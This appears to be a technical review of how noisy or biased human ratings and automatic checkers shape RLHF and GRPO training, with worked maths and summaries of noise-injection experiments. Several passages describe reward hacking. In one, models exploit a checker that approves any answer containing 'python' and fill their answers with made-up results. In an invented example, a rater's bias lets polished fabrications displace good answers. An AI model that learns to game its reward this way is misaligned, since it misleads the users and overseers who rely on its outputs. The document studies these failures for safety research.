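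As a result, training changes the policy less. With β at 1, training on clean labels quadruples the odds of an answer that 80% of raters prefer. A flip rate of 0.1 reduces that factor from 4 to 2.8, and a flip rate of 0.3 reduces it to 1.6. At a flip rate of 0.3, a developer could restore the factor of 4 by raising β to about 2.8, but that would also magnify any other fault in the reward model.

Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the shrunken preference gap but doesn't restore the original one. Detecting the smaller gap also takes more labels, by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. That factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1, 6 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4.

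### Approvals as rewards

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when approvals are used directly as rewards. The paper is mainly about automatic checkers, such as tests that run a program's code, but it lists human labels among the sources of error. The same mathematics applies to anyone who approves or rejects outputs one at a time.

The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of outputs, and each output gets a reward of 1 if the rater approves it and 0 otherwise. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes outputs with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

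Suppose a share p of the outputs for a prompt is bad. Good outputs earn TPR on average and bad ones earn FPR, so the average reward over all outputs is q = TPR − J × p. Because each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). After the subtraction and division, the average results are

good outputs: (TPR − q) / σ = J × p / σ

bad outputs: (FPR − q) / σ = −J × (1 − p) / σ

The gap between them is J/σ. Rad and colleagues show that the share of bad outputs then changes at a rate

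change in p ∝ −(J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

The bracketed term is small when nearly all outputs are good or nearly all are bad, because most groups then contain little to compare. With a perfect rater, training moves fastest when half of the outputs are bad. The next table gives the gap at that point for several raters.

| TPR | FPR | J | σ | Gap, J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
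| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

A rater who approves 60% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones makes training a fifth as fast as a perfect rater would. A more lenient rater, who approves 90% of good outputs and 70% of bad ones, has the same J but a slightly larger gap of 0.5. Subtracting the group average removes the effect of leniency, much as a comparison does, but dividing by σ restores a little of it, because the lenient rater's rewards vary less and the division enlarges them more. A strict rater who approved 30% and 10% would also have a gap of 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that some versions of GRPO leave out the division. In those versions, the gap equals J, and all three raters would train the policy at the same speed.

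If J is positive, training makes bad outputs rarer until almost none are left. If J is zero, good and bad outputs receive the same average reward, so training doesn't tend to change their shares. If J is negative, bad outputs receive more reward on average than good ones and eventually replace them.

A developer who knew that a rater's J was negative could make the rater useful by reversing every verdict. No similar fix works when J is zero. The correction for noisy rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) divides by 1 − FPR − FNR, where FNR is the share of good outputs that the checker rejects. This divisor equals J, so the correction is undefined when J is zero.

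### Whether noise changes the end point

Rad and colleagues sum up their result as "rate, not fate". In their equations any rater with a positive J eventually removes all bad outputs, and a weaker rater only takes longer. They estimate that a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect rater. (Their printed equation gives the ratio of the two speeds as 1/J, but their derivation implies J.)

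Doubling the number of steps is about right near the middle of training but too optimistic later. According to the equation, training with a rater who approves 75% of good outputs and 25% of bad ones takes 2.4 times as many steps as training with a perfect rater to cut the share of bad outputs from 50% to 10%, and nearly 5 times as many to cut it from 50% to 1%. With a perfect rater, a rare bad output stands out because it is the only one in its group to earn nothing. The weaker rater also rejects a quarter of the good outputs, so the bad one no longer stands out. Rad and colleagues show mathematically that late in training, the share of bad outputs falls in proportion to 1/t² if the rater approves every good output, where t is the number of steps, but only in proportion to 1/t if the rater rejects some.

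When training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as RLHF normally does, weak discrimination changes the end point of training. With approvals as rewards, the exact solution given earlier multiplies the odds of a good output by e^(βJ). If half of the starting model's outputs are good and β is 5, a perfect rater leads to a policy whose outputs are good 99% of the time. A rater with a J of 0.2 leads to only 73%, and further training at the same β won't improve it.

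Rad and colleagues find the same pattern in their equations. With a penalty, the share of bad outputs settles at a level that depends on J. If J is positive, that level is between zero and the starting share. The penalty also prevents a rater with a negative J from driving out good outputs altogether. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and likewise conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but lower final accuracy when the developer uses a penalty or has a fixed training budget. "Rate, not fate" therefore describes training without a penalty and with unlimited time, which is not how developers usually train on human ratings.

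### Selection, rare behaviours and drift

Rad and colleagues compare this process to natural selection. In evolutionary biology, the replicator equation describes how the share of each type in a population changes:

change in share of type i = share of i × (fitness of i − average fitness)

Rad and colleagues use "behaviour" to mean a recurring way of answering a prompt, such as a particular method of solving a problem. A behaviour is like a type of organism, and its average reward is like its fitness. Behaviours that earn more reward than the current average become more common, and the others become less common. A rater with weak discrimination is like an environment in which fit and unfit organisms have almost the same number of offspring.

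GRPO doesn't match the replicator equation exactly. Under the equation, two equally fit types keep the same ratio forever, but under GRPO the more common one gains on the other, because each update strengthens a behaviour in proportion to how often it appeared in the samples. Suppose three correct methods make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the good outputs, and the rater approves all three equally often. A method's share grows only if it is above the sum of the squared shares, here 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The most common method therefore grows and the other two shrink, until eventually only the first is left. That method may not be the best of the three. It takes over because it was the most common when training began and the rater didn't approve either of the others more often.

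Bad behaviours follow the opposite pattern while J is positive. The most common one declines fastest, so the remaining errors spread over many kinds, which slows their removal. If J is negative, the two patterns swap, and the errors concentrate on whichever kind was most common.

A behaviour that the policy never produces cannot spread, because raters have no chance to approve it. If every output for a prompt is bad, even a perfect rater rejects the whole group, so all the rewards are equal and training doesn't change the policy. Very rare behaviours have nearly the same problem, since one that appears once in 10,000 outputs will turn up in fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight. Rad and colleagues link this to evidence that training with automatic checkers mostly helps models get answers right on the first attempt, while the range of problems they can solve in many attempts may shrink.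 But their equations describe only a single prompt. In a real language model, strengthening a behaviour on one prompt can make it more common on others, so a behaviour that is absent from a prompt's outputs at first may appear later.

Chance matters most when J is zero. Training then produces no change on average, but a finite group rarely matches the average. If a group has four outputs of each kind, a rater who approves at random might approve three of one kind and one of the other, and training would strengthen the kind approved more often. Over many updates the shares drift randomly, as gene frequencies do in small populations through genetic drift. The drift is proportional to the learning rate and shrinks with the square root of the group size, so it is half as large with groups of 32 as with groups of 8. A behaviour whose share drifts close to zero is unlikely to recover. A policy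 trained on uninformative ratings can therefore settle into behaviours that no rater preferred.

Some results with random rewards don't fit this account. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which random rewards raised one mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to write Python programs. They trained it on 10,239 problems and tested it on 594 others. They checked whether each program was correct using unit tests, which run a program and check its results, then randomly reversed some of the verdicts to simulate checkers with different error rates. They used groups of eight programs and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, trained for 1,410 steps, and ran each setting five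 times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The changes were all in the predicted direction, and the gains ranked in the same order as J. A checker that rejected 70% of correct programs still produced a useful improvement. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended.

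Of the two checkers with a J of 0.3, the one that wrongly rejected correct programs did better than the one that wrongly approved incorrect ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to their prediction about late training, but that prediction implies the opposite, because the share of bad outputs should eventually fall faster when the checker approves every good one. The size of σ early in training is a better explanation. If 87% of programs are wrong, the gap J/σ is about 1.6 for the checker that never approves a wrong program and 0.7 for the one that approves 70% of them. Groups of only eight reduce the stricter checker's advantage, since it rejects every program in most groups and those groups provide no training signal, but by the same calculation it still has an advantage.

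The collapse at a J of −0.1 is much larger than the equations imply. At the starting accuracy, they give a decline about a fifteenth as fast as the improvement with a perfect checker, yet the model lost more points than training with the perfect checker added. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer outputs that exceed the length limit. The training software gave those outputs a reward of zero even when the program was correct, which would lower J further. It is also easier to break a program than to learn to write a correct one, and the equations don't account for this difference because they only divide outputs into good and bad.

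All the errors in this experiment were random and independent, with fixed rates. The results therefore support the theory under its assumptions, for one model and one task, but don't show whether people's ratings meet those assumptions.

### When the assumptions fail

The easiest assumption to relax is that rewards are binary. If raters or a reward model give scores instead, the average score of good outputs minus the average score of bad ones replaces J, and the same subtraction and division produce a gap equal to that difference divided by σ. The assumption that every output is either good or bad is harder to drop, because many answers to everyday questions are partly right, and no single J then describes how well the rater ranks them.

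Error rates also change over time. The equations allow for this because they give the direction of training at each moment, but Rad and colleagues kept the rates fixed in their experiment. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a checker that judged answers without a reference solution. The share of bad answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. If such a checker approved 90% of good answers throughout, its J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The study compared different models rather than following one through training, so it is only indirect evidence of how error rates change during training.

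For human raters, the most important assumption is that the rater approves all bad outputs equally often. Rater L, who favoured longer answers, shows why this may fail. When a rater compares a good answer with a bad one, the equivalent of J is twice the accuracy minus 1, because choosing the good answer means rejecting the bad one. Raters R and L are both right 70% of the time, so both have a J of 0.4 overall. R's J is 0.4 whichever answer is longer, but L's is 0.9 when the good answer is longer and −0.1 when it is shorter.

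In an invented example, half of a model's outputs are good, 40% contain obvious errors, and 10% are polished fabrications, such as a fluent summary of a study that doesn't exist. The rater approves 70% of the good outputs, 20% of those with obvious errors and 90% of the fabrications. That is 34% of bad outputs overall, so J is a respectable 0.36. But J is 0.5 when good outputs are compared only with obvious errors, and −0.2 when they are compared only with fabrications.

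The next table shows how the three shares change under the replicator equation. The equation's solution has the same form as the formula for the trained policy, with each starting share multiplied by e^(amount of training × approval rate).

| Amount of training | Good | Obvious errors | Fabrications | Overall J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 63% | 18% | 19% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 62% | 4% | 34% | −0.12 |
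| 10 | 40% | 0.2% | 60% | −0.20 |
| 20 | 8% | 0% | 92% | −0.20 |

At first the model improves, because training removes obvious errors faster than it adds fabrications. The share of good outputs peaks at 65%, exactly when overall J reaches zero, and then falls. Overall J falls even though the rater hasn't changed, because it is an average over the bad outputs the model currently produces, and training has removed the ones the rater was good at catching. GRPO would spread fabrications more slowly while they are rare, because its updates depend on how often a behaviour occurs, but they would still eventually dominate.

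A kind of bad output can also spread for a while when its own J is positive, because training makes a kind of output more common whenever raters approve it more often than the current average. The average approval rate at the start of this example is 52%, so a kind that the rater approves 60% of the time would become more common at first, then rarer once the average had risen above 60%. Similarly, if the rater approved only 30% of correct but terse answers, training would make them rarer from the start.

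Experiments with automatic checkers suggest that this happens in practice. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to do arithmetic with a checker that wrongly approved any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the models began to write code-like text with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Before training, the models solved about 20% of the problems, so the checker approved about that share of ordinary attempts, but it approved every answer containing the word.

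That checker also approved every correct answer, so J was zero rather than negative for wrong answers containing the word. Accuracy still collapsed because a model that usually gets sums wrong cannot reliably produce correct answers, but it can reliably answer in a particular way, and training compares the approval rates of different ways of answering. J therefore has to describe behaviours that the policy can reliably repeat, which sorting finished outputs into right and wrong may not reveal. Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither overall error rates nor overall J predicted which runs would collapse. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of automatic checkers in mathematics, also addresses this distinction between the size of an error and its pattern. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for errors of this kind the largest gap in the field.

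Wrong outputs that always pass do not necessarily become more common during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 Python tasks whose unit tests let some wrong programs through. Such a program passes every time, so it gets the same reward as a correct one, and the tests have a J of zero between the two. If nothing else separates them, wrong programs should remain a constant share of the approved ones. In the main experiment, that share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It also stayed flat in a second family of models and declined in a third.

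Zhang found that the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. The wrong programs that passed on the worst-affected task were all different from one another, so there was no single trick for the model to repeat. The share of wrong programs did not grow over the original 400 training steps, or when Zhang continued training to 800. On inspection, only about half of the supposedly wrong programs were definitely wrong. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for larger models or much longer training.

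A developer needs enough labelled examples of each kind of output to estimate J for that kind. In the invented example, a random test set of 100 outputs would contain about 10 fabrications. If the rater approved 9 of them, the true approval rate could plausibly be between 56% and nearly 100%, too wide a range to tell whether J is positive or negative. A larger sample taken before training would determine the sign of J for the kinds of error the developer had thought to look for, but the mixture of outputs would still change later. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

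## Experiments that add errors to the ratings

Researchers test how many wrong ratings training can tolerate by taking ratings they treat as correct, making a known share of them wrong, and training on the result. Most of the errors are simulated, but some come from automatic checkers, and in one experiment they came from people writing reference answers. None of these experiments starts from the known mistakes of human raters comparing answers, so the results apply to human feedback only to the extent that the added errors resemble those mistakes.

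### Random flips in comparison labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply helpfully in conversations. They used the model to generate eight answers to each prompt and grouped these into four pairs. They then used a reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human choices, to decide which answer in each pair counted as better. They made between 5% and 50% of the labels disagree with the reward model's scores, and trained T5-Large on the labels with Direct Preference Optimization, which needs no separate reward model. They measured the win rate, which is how often the large reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's.

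In both tasks the win rate was still above 50% when 45% of the labels were wrong. Below a noise rate of 30%, another ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% it could lower it by 20 to 30. The formula for random flips explains much of this difference, since going from 10% to 20% noise removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of it. Early losses are also harder to see in the win rate, because a narrow win counts as much as an easy one.

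At 50% noise, the win rate dropped below 50%, so training had made the model worse. Training on uninformative labels still changes a model, and an arbitrary change to a working model is more likely to harm it than help.

Wu looked at the reward model instead of the policy. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the HH-RLHF training pairs, then trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion), on each version. The test pairs kept their original human labels.

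For DeBERTa, accuracy on the test pairs fell by 0.9 points at 10% corruption, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%. The reward margin (the average score of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones) shrank much faster, halving at 16% corruption for DeBERTa and at 33% for Gemma.

Random flips affect the two measures differently. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and with enough data, flipping fewer than 50% of the ratings leaves that order unchanged. The margin between the scores shrinks because the flips weaken the training signal.

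The formula also predicts that the margin should halve at a flip rate of 25% when preferences are weak, and at a lower rate when they are strong. DeBERTa's result fits this, but Gemma's margin halves at a higher flip rate than the formula allows. Wu suggests that larger reward models withstand more noise, but two models that also differ in design are weak evidence for a trend. Wu also estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels were already wrong, so the total error rate when DeBERTa's margin halved would be roughly 25%.

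Individual rankings can also change a lot while accuracy stays stable. At 10% corruption, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Retraining with a different random seed would probably cause some of this reordering even without corruption.

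Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release. People found it only by reading the data, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. In Wu's experiment, statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but these tests need either several reward models or a clean one for comparison, and developers rarely have either.

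Wu tested whether weaker reward models choose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it rated highest (best-of-N selection). Wu then scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original, clean labels. Selection by that same model improved the answers by 0.335 points. The gain shrank as label corruption rose and vanished at 50%. The 0.335 figure is probably too high, because the clean model was judging its own selections.

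Every reward model gave its selected answers higher scores as N grew, including the one trained on data with 50% corruption. This is bound to happen, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight. A developer who watched only these scores would see steady progress even if the answers were not improving.

Pure noise made Gao and colleagues' policy worse, but in Wu's experiment it only stopped best-of-N from helping. Best-of-N always returns something the starting model wrote, so a useless reward model makes the selection random but cannot lower the average quality.

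### Errors on close pairs

Careful raters make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equal, so simulated errors should perhaps be more common on those pairs. Gao and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, the simulated rater picked the better answer with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference between the large reward model's scores for the two answers and γ sets the amount of noise. In the second, they added random noise to each score before comparing the two. To get a 20% error rate on the summaries with the first method, they set γ to 0.9. The label was then wrong 27% of the time for a pair with a gap of 0.9 and 2% for a pair with a gap of 3.6.

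At equal error rates, both methods did about as much harm as flipping labels without considering the gap. Gao and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on the rate of noise rather than its type.

Wu's results seem to contradict this. Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins in one version and the 30% with the largest margins in another. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both reward models, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, reversing the close pairs changed the order of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear pairs and 20% for a random 30% of all pairs.

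The experiments differ mainly in how often the rating of a given pair was wrong. The error rate of Gao and colleagues' simulated raters approaches 50% on close pairs but never passes it, so the ratings of similar pairs still favor the right answer on average. Wu reversed the rating of every close pair, which gave the reward model consistent evidence for the wrong answer, as if the raters' J on close pairs were −1. This is closer to a bias than to random error, even though Wu's overall corruption rate was only 30%.

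That explains why the kind of error mattered in only one of the two experiments, but not why close pairs mattered more than clear ones. Wu says close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. But under the Bradley–Terry loss, the largest adjustments come from pairs where the label contradicts a wide gap in the model's scores, so reversing the clear pairs should do more damage.

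A simple calculation is consistent with this. Suppose a single measure of quality decides every comparison and differences in quality follow a bell curve. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest quality gaps would weaken the overall link between quality and labels by about 14%, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps would turn it slightly negative.

Real reward models use many features, so this calculation may leave out whatever produced Wu's result. Wu also doesn't explain how the margins used to sort the pairs were calculated. The claim that errors on close pairs are especially harmful therefore needs a second experiment before developers rely on it. It is safer to conclude that consistent errors within one group of pairs can do much more harm than developers would expect from the overall error rate.

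If human raters choose at random when they can't see a difference in quality between two answers, their errors resemble those that Gao and colleagues simulated. If they all pick the longer answer instead, they will mislabel every such pair in which the shorter answer is better, and their errors will resemble Wu's.

### Shifted and scrambled rating scales

When raters are asked how much better one answer is than another, they can pick the better answer but misjudge the size of the difference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compared answers on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The paper's reward model learns the boundaries between the levels and the answers' scores together.

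The researchers simulated two kinds of error in 25% to 100% of the human labels. The milder kind moved a label by one level, as a rater with a skewed idea of the scale might. Even with every label moved, the reward model scored about as well as it did without added errors on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. Its average ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 across the error rates, against 0.843 without added errors. If all labels move one level in the same direction, they mostly keep their order, and the reward model can move the boundaries between levels to match. The training method can adjust for this response bias because the bias doesn't favour any property of the answers.

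The harsher kind of error replaced labels with levels drawn at random. Replacing 25% of them made no clear difference, and the reward model still learned something useful at 50%. A random level points in the right direction three times in seven and is a tie once in seven, so replacing half of the labels reverses only about 21% of the preferences. The results therefore agree with the experiments on flipped labels, where reward models also kept most of their accuracy at similar rates of reversal.

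### Checker errors that change from one attempt to the next

Experiments with automatic checkers seem to have produced conflicting results about noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used GRPO to train several language models to solve short Python problems. Most of their results are for Qwen3 8B, which has eight billion parameters. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation, each with three unit tests. They scored each model by the average share of tests its programs passed, with a small penalty for a missing code block.

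In the main experiment, Plesner and colleagues simulated errors by reversing the verdicts on a whole group of programs at once. Qwen3 8B scored 0.49 before training and 0.890 after training with correct verdicts. With error rates of up to 20%, its final score was within one point of 0.890. It was 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they do not claim that training tolerates a 20% error rate in general.

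Reversing every verdict in a group is an unusually mild error. GRPO compares each program with the others in its group, so this exactly reverses the update. If it happens with probability p below 1/2, the average update still points in the right direction and is 1 − 2p times as large, as with flipped comparisons. If all the programs in a group are correct, they still all receive the same verdict after the reversal, so the error has no effect.

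When all eight programs in a group are correct, independent mistakes can create a false contrast, because the checker may reject one and approve the other seven. At an error rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.883 when whole groups were reversed, 0.863 when the errors hit individual programs and 0.852 when they hit individual tests. Most of these comparisons use only one or two training runs per setting for each kind of independent error, but GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, showed the same pattern. People who judge outputs one at a time probably make errors more like the independent ones, for which the loss at a 10% error rate was about two to three points.

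Plesner and colleagues also tried a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3 8B answered 54% correctly before training and about 60% afterwards, whether the error rate was zero, 5% or 30%. They ran each setting once and reported the best score during training, so it may be partly luck that the three results match.

### Errors that repeat

All of these simulations redrew the errors whenever the model tried a problem again. With a wrong answer key, the correct answer is marked wrong and the same wrong answer is marked correct on every attempt. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with such keys, using wrong answers that the same model had written before training.

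Accuracy fell by about 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. With all keys wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. During training, the model with wrong keys earned on average 149% more reward than it did with correct keys, because it was already inclined to give those wrong answers. Its responses also became shorter, which Zhu and Kang interpret as a sign of weaker reasoning.

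Zhu and Kang's most relevant evidence for human error comes from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. People wrote its reference queries. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 600 examples and corrected 372 of them (62%). They then trained five language models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected sample. On a test set with corrected answers, the models trained on the original sample were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected one. The people who made these errors were writing answers rather than rating them.

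The titles of the two papers exaggerate their disagreement. At 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues found a loss of under one point, and Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points. But the difference is larger as a share of what training could gain. Plesner and colleagues' model improved by about 40 points with correct verdicts, partly because it learned to finish its answers in the right format. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, training with correct keys led to scores only about ten points higher than training with entirely wrong ones, so 10% wrong keys removed roughly a seventh of that benefit.

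Repeated errors can do more harm than random ones because they favor the same wrong answers each time. If a checker flips 10% of its verdicts at random, training on each problem still favors the right answer on average. If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, training favors the right answer at full strength on 90% of the problems and a wrong answer on the rest, however often the model repeats them. More training helps with random flips but can entrench the wrong answers.

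Errors that repeat do not always do measurable harm. Zhang's study of leaky test suites, in which wrong programs did not spread during training, also tested whether fixing the tests produces better models. In a preregistered analysis, Zhang compared models trained with the original tests, about three per task, to models trained with a separate set of about 105 per task. The models trained with the weaker tests collected 8.37 points more reward but scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for this loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

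In this study, training improved both sets of models only slightly, by less than three points on new problems of the same kind and by less than two on a second benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points would be around a third of that benefit. On the new problems whose original tests were leaky, the models trained with the weaker tests did 1.6 points worse. However, Zhang chose this comparison only after seeing the data, and the difference did not clearly recur in two other model families.

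Correct programs and some wrong ones passed the leaky tests, so correct programs still scored higher than most wrong ones. A correct answer never matches a wrong answer key, which may be why Zhu and Kang found a larger effect.

Zhang could also predict where the errors would occur. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model, took those that passed the original tests, and calculated the share that failed the larger set. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs approved during training that were wrong. Developers could run a similar check on human raters by having experts review a sample of approved answers for each type of prompt.

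Egashira and colleagues varied how consistently their arithmetic checker made a particular error. When it approved wrong answers containing the word "python" 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. One model at first followed the same path to collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the checker approved these answers 50% of the time, the models did not exploit the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

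In the 50% version, using the word would still have helped at the start. The models then solved about 20% of the problems, so answers with the word would have passed about 60% of the time. The models presumably learned to do the arithmetic before the word became common, and correct answers then passed more often. A partly consistent bias may therefore do lasting damage only if the model learns to exploit it before learning to do the task properly.

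AI judges make errors of both sorts, and the effect of these errors depends heavily on the judge. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a judge of four billion parameters, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90% of correct outputs, but a smaller share of the weaker judge's approvals were correct. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges assessed different programs because each was training a different model. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of the weaker judge's faults caused the decline.

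### Why random rewards appeared to help

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards or wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a model trained on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong came within 5% of the same model trained on correct ones. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any gain from them must come from something else.

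One proposed explanation for the improvement is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one round of updates can change the probability of each word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a word at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally often, but clipping restricts more of the increases for rare words. The model then becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write. Shao and colleagues attributed the improvement to reasoning patterns that the models had learned before this stage of training. If clipping strengthens a pattern that works well, accuracy rises even though random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

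Zhu and Kang dispute the finding about wrong answer keys. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that eight were right, often because a problem had more than one valid answer or the checker didn't recognise the same answer written differently. After a fuller check they removed 16.4% of the data. Training on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys, improved the model no more than rewarding correct formatting did. Training with random whole numbers as keys left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model.

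One possible reason for the fall is that GRPO gives more weight to rare approvals, so the model learns a lot from lucky guesses. GRPO subtracts the group's mean rating from each answer's rating and divides by the standard deviation. If only one answer in a group of 16 happens to match a random key, its result is about 3.9, compared with 1 for each approved answer when half the group passes.

However, a random answer key differs from a random reward because only answers that match the key are rewarded, whereas with a coin flip any answer is rewarded equally often. Zhu and Kang did not test coin-flip rewards, so their results do not refute that part of the original finding. It is unclear how widely that part applies. Uninformative verdicts added only 0.6 points in Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, and Plesner and colleagues left mathematics out of their experiment because earlier results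 with Qwen models varied so much.

An improvement after training therefore does not prove that the ratings were informative. A developer can check by training a second copy of the model with random rewards, or with rewards for format alone, and crediting the ratings only with any improvement beyond that of the second copy.

### How much error training tolerated

The table lists the main results. Its error rates are not directly comparable, because a flipped comparison, a wrong answer key and a leaky test each remove a different amount of information.

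| Error | Origin | Rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped comparisons (Gao and colleagues) | Simulated | 45% | Win rate still above 50% |
| Flipped comparisons (Wu, DeBERTa) | Simulated | 30% | Accuracy down 4.5 points |
| Flipped comparisons (Wu) | Simulated | 16% and 33% | Reward margin halved |
| Ratings moved one level (Afsharrad and colleagues) | Simulated | Up to 100% | Little change on RewardBench |
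| Verdicts reversed for whole groups (Plesner and colleagues) | Simulated | 30% | Score down about 2 points |
| Wrong answer keys (Zhu and Kang) | Written by a model | 10% | Accuracy down 1.5 points |
| Wrong reference queries (Zhu and Kang) | Human | 62% | Accuracy down 5.7 to 12.1 points |
| Leaky tests (Zhang) | Automatic checker | About 15% of approved programs | Score down 0.2 points |

Random errors in up to about 20% or 30% of ratings usually lower accuracy by a few points or less. The same error rates can halve the reward margin, so a developer who measures only accuracy will underestimate how much the training signal has weakened. Keeping the drop in accuracy small depends on having enough data and training steps to make up for the weaker signal.

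No similar figure exists for errors that repeat, because the same overall error rate can be almost harmless or ruinous depending on which answers the errors favour. Zhu and Kang object to simulating errors as random flips because a program normally gives the same verdict each time it checks the same answer. Human raters are less consistent than programs, so random flips describe part of their error well. The errors that raters share, such as favouring long or confident answers, behave more like those from a faulty answer key.

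## How a shared rater preference becomes model behaviour

When raters share a preference, a reward model learns it as part of what makes an answer good, and training then pushes the AI system towards answers that fit it. Raters R and L from the opening example illustrate the first step, since both choose the right answer in 70% of pairs, but R's mistakes are random and L favours longer answers.

### Reward weights fitted to the two raters

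Suppose a reward model registers only two things about an answer, whether it is right and whether it is long, and adds points for each:

reward = a × [1 if right, otherwise 0] + b × [1 if long, otherwise 0]

Each pair in the example has one right and one wrong answer, one long and the other short. If a is the weight on correctness and b the weight on length, the right answer leads by a + b points when it is the long one and by a − b when it is the short one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this lead equals the log odds that the rater picks the right answer. L picks it 95% of the time when it is longer, so a + b = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and 45% of the time when it is shorter, so a − b = log(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. L's weights are therefore 1.37 for correctness and 1.57 for length. R picks the right answer 70% of the time in both cases, so R's weights are 0.85 for correctness and 0 for length.

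| Answer | Reward fitted to R | Reward fitted to L |
|---|---|---|
| Right and long | 0.85 | 2.94 |
| Right and short | 0.85 | 1.37 |
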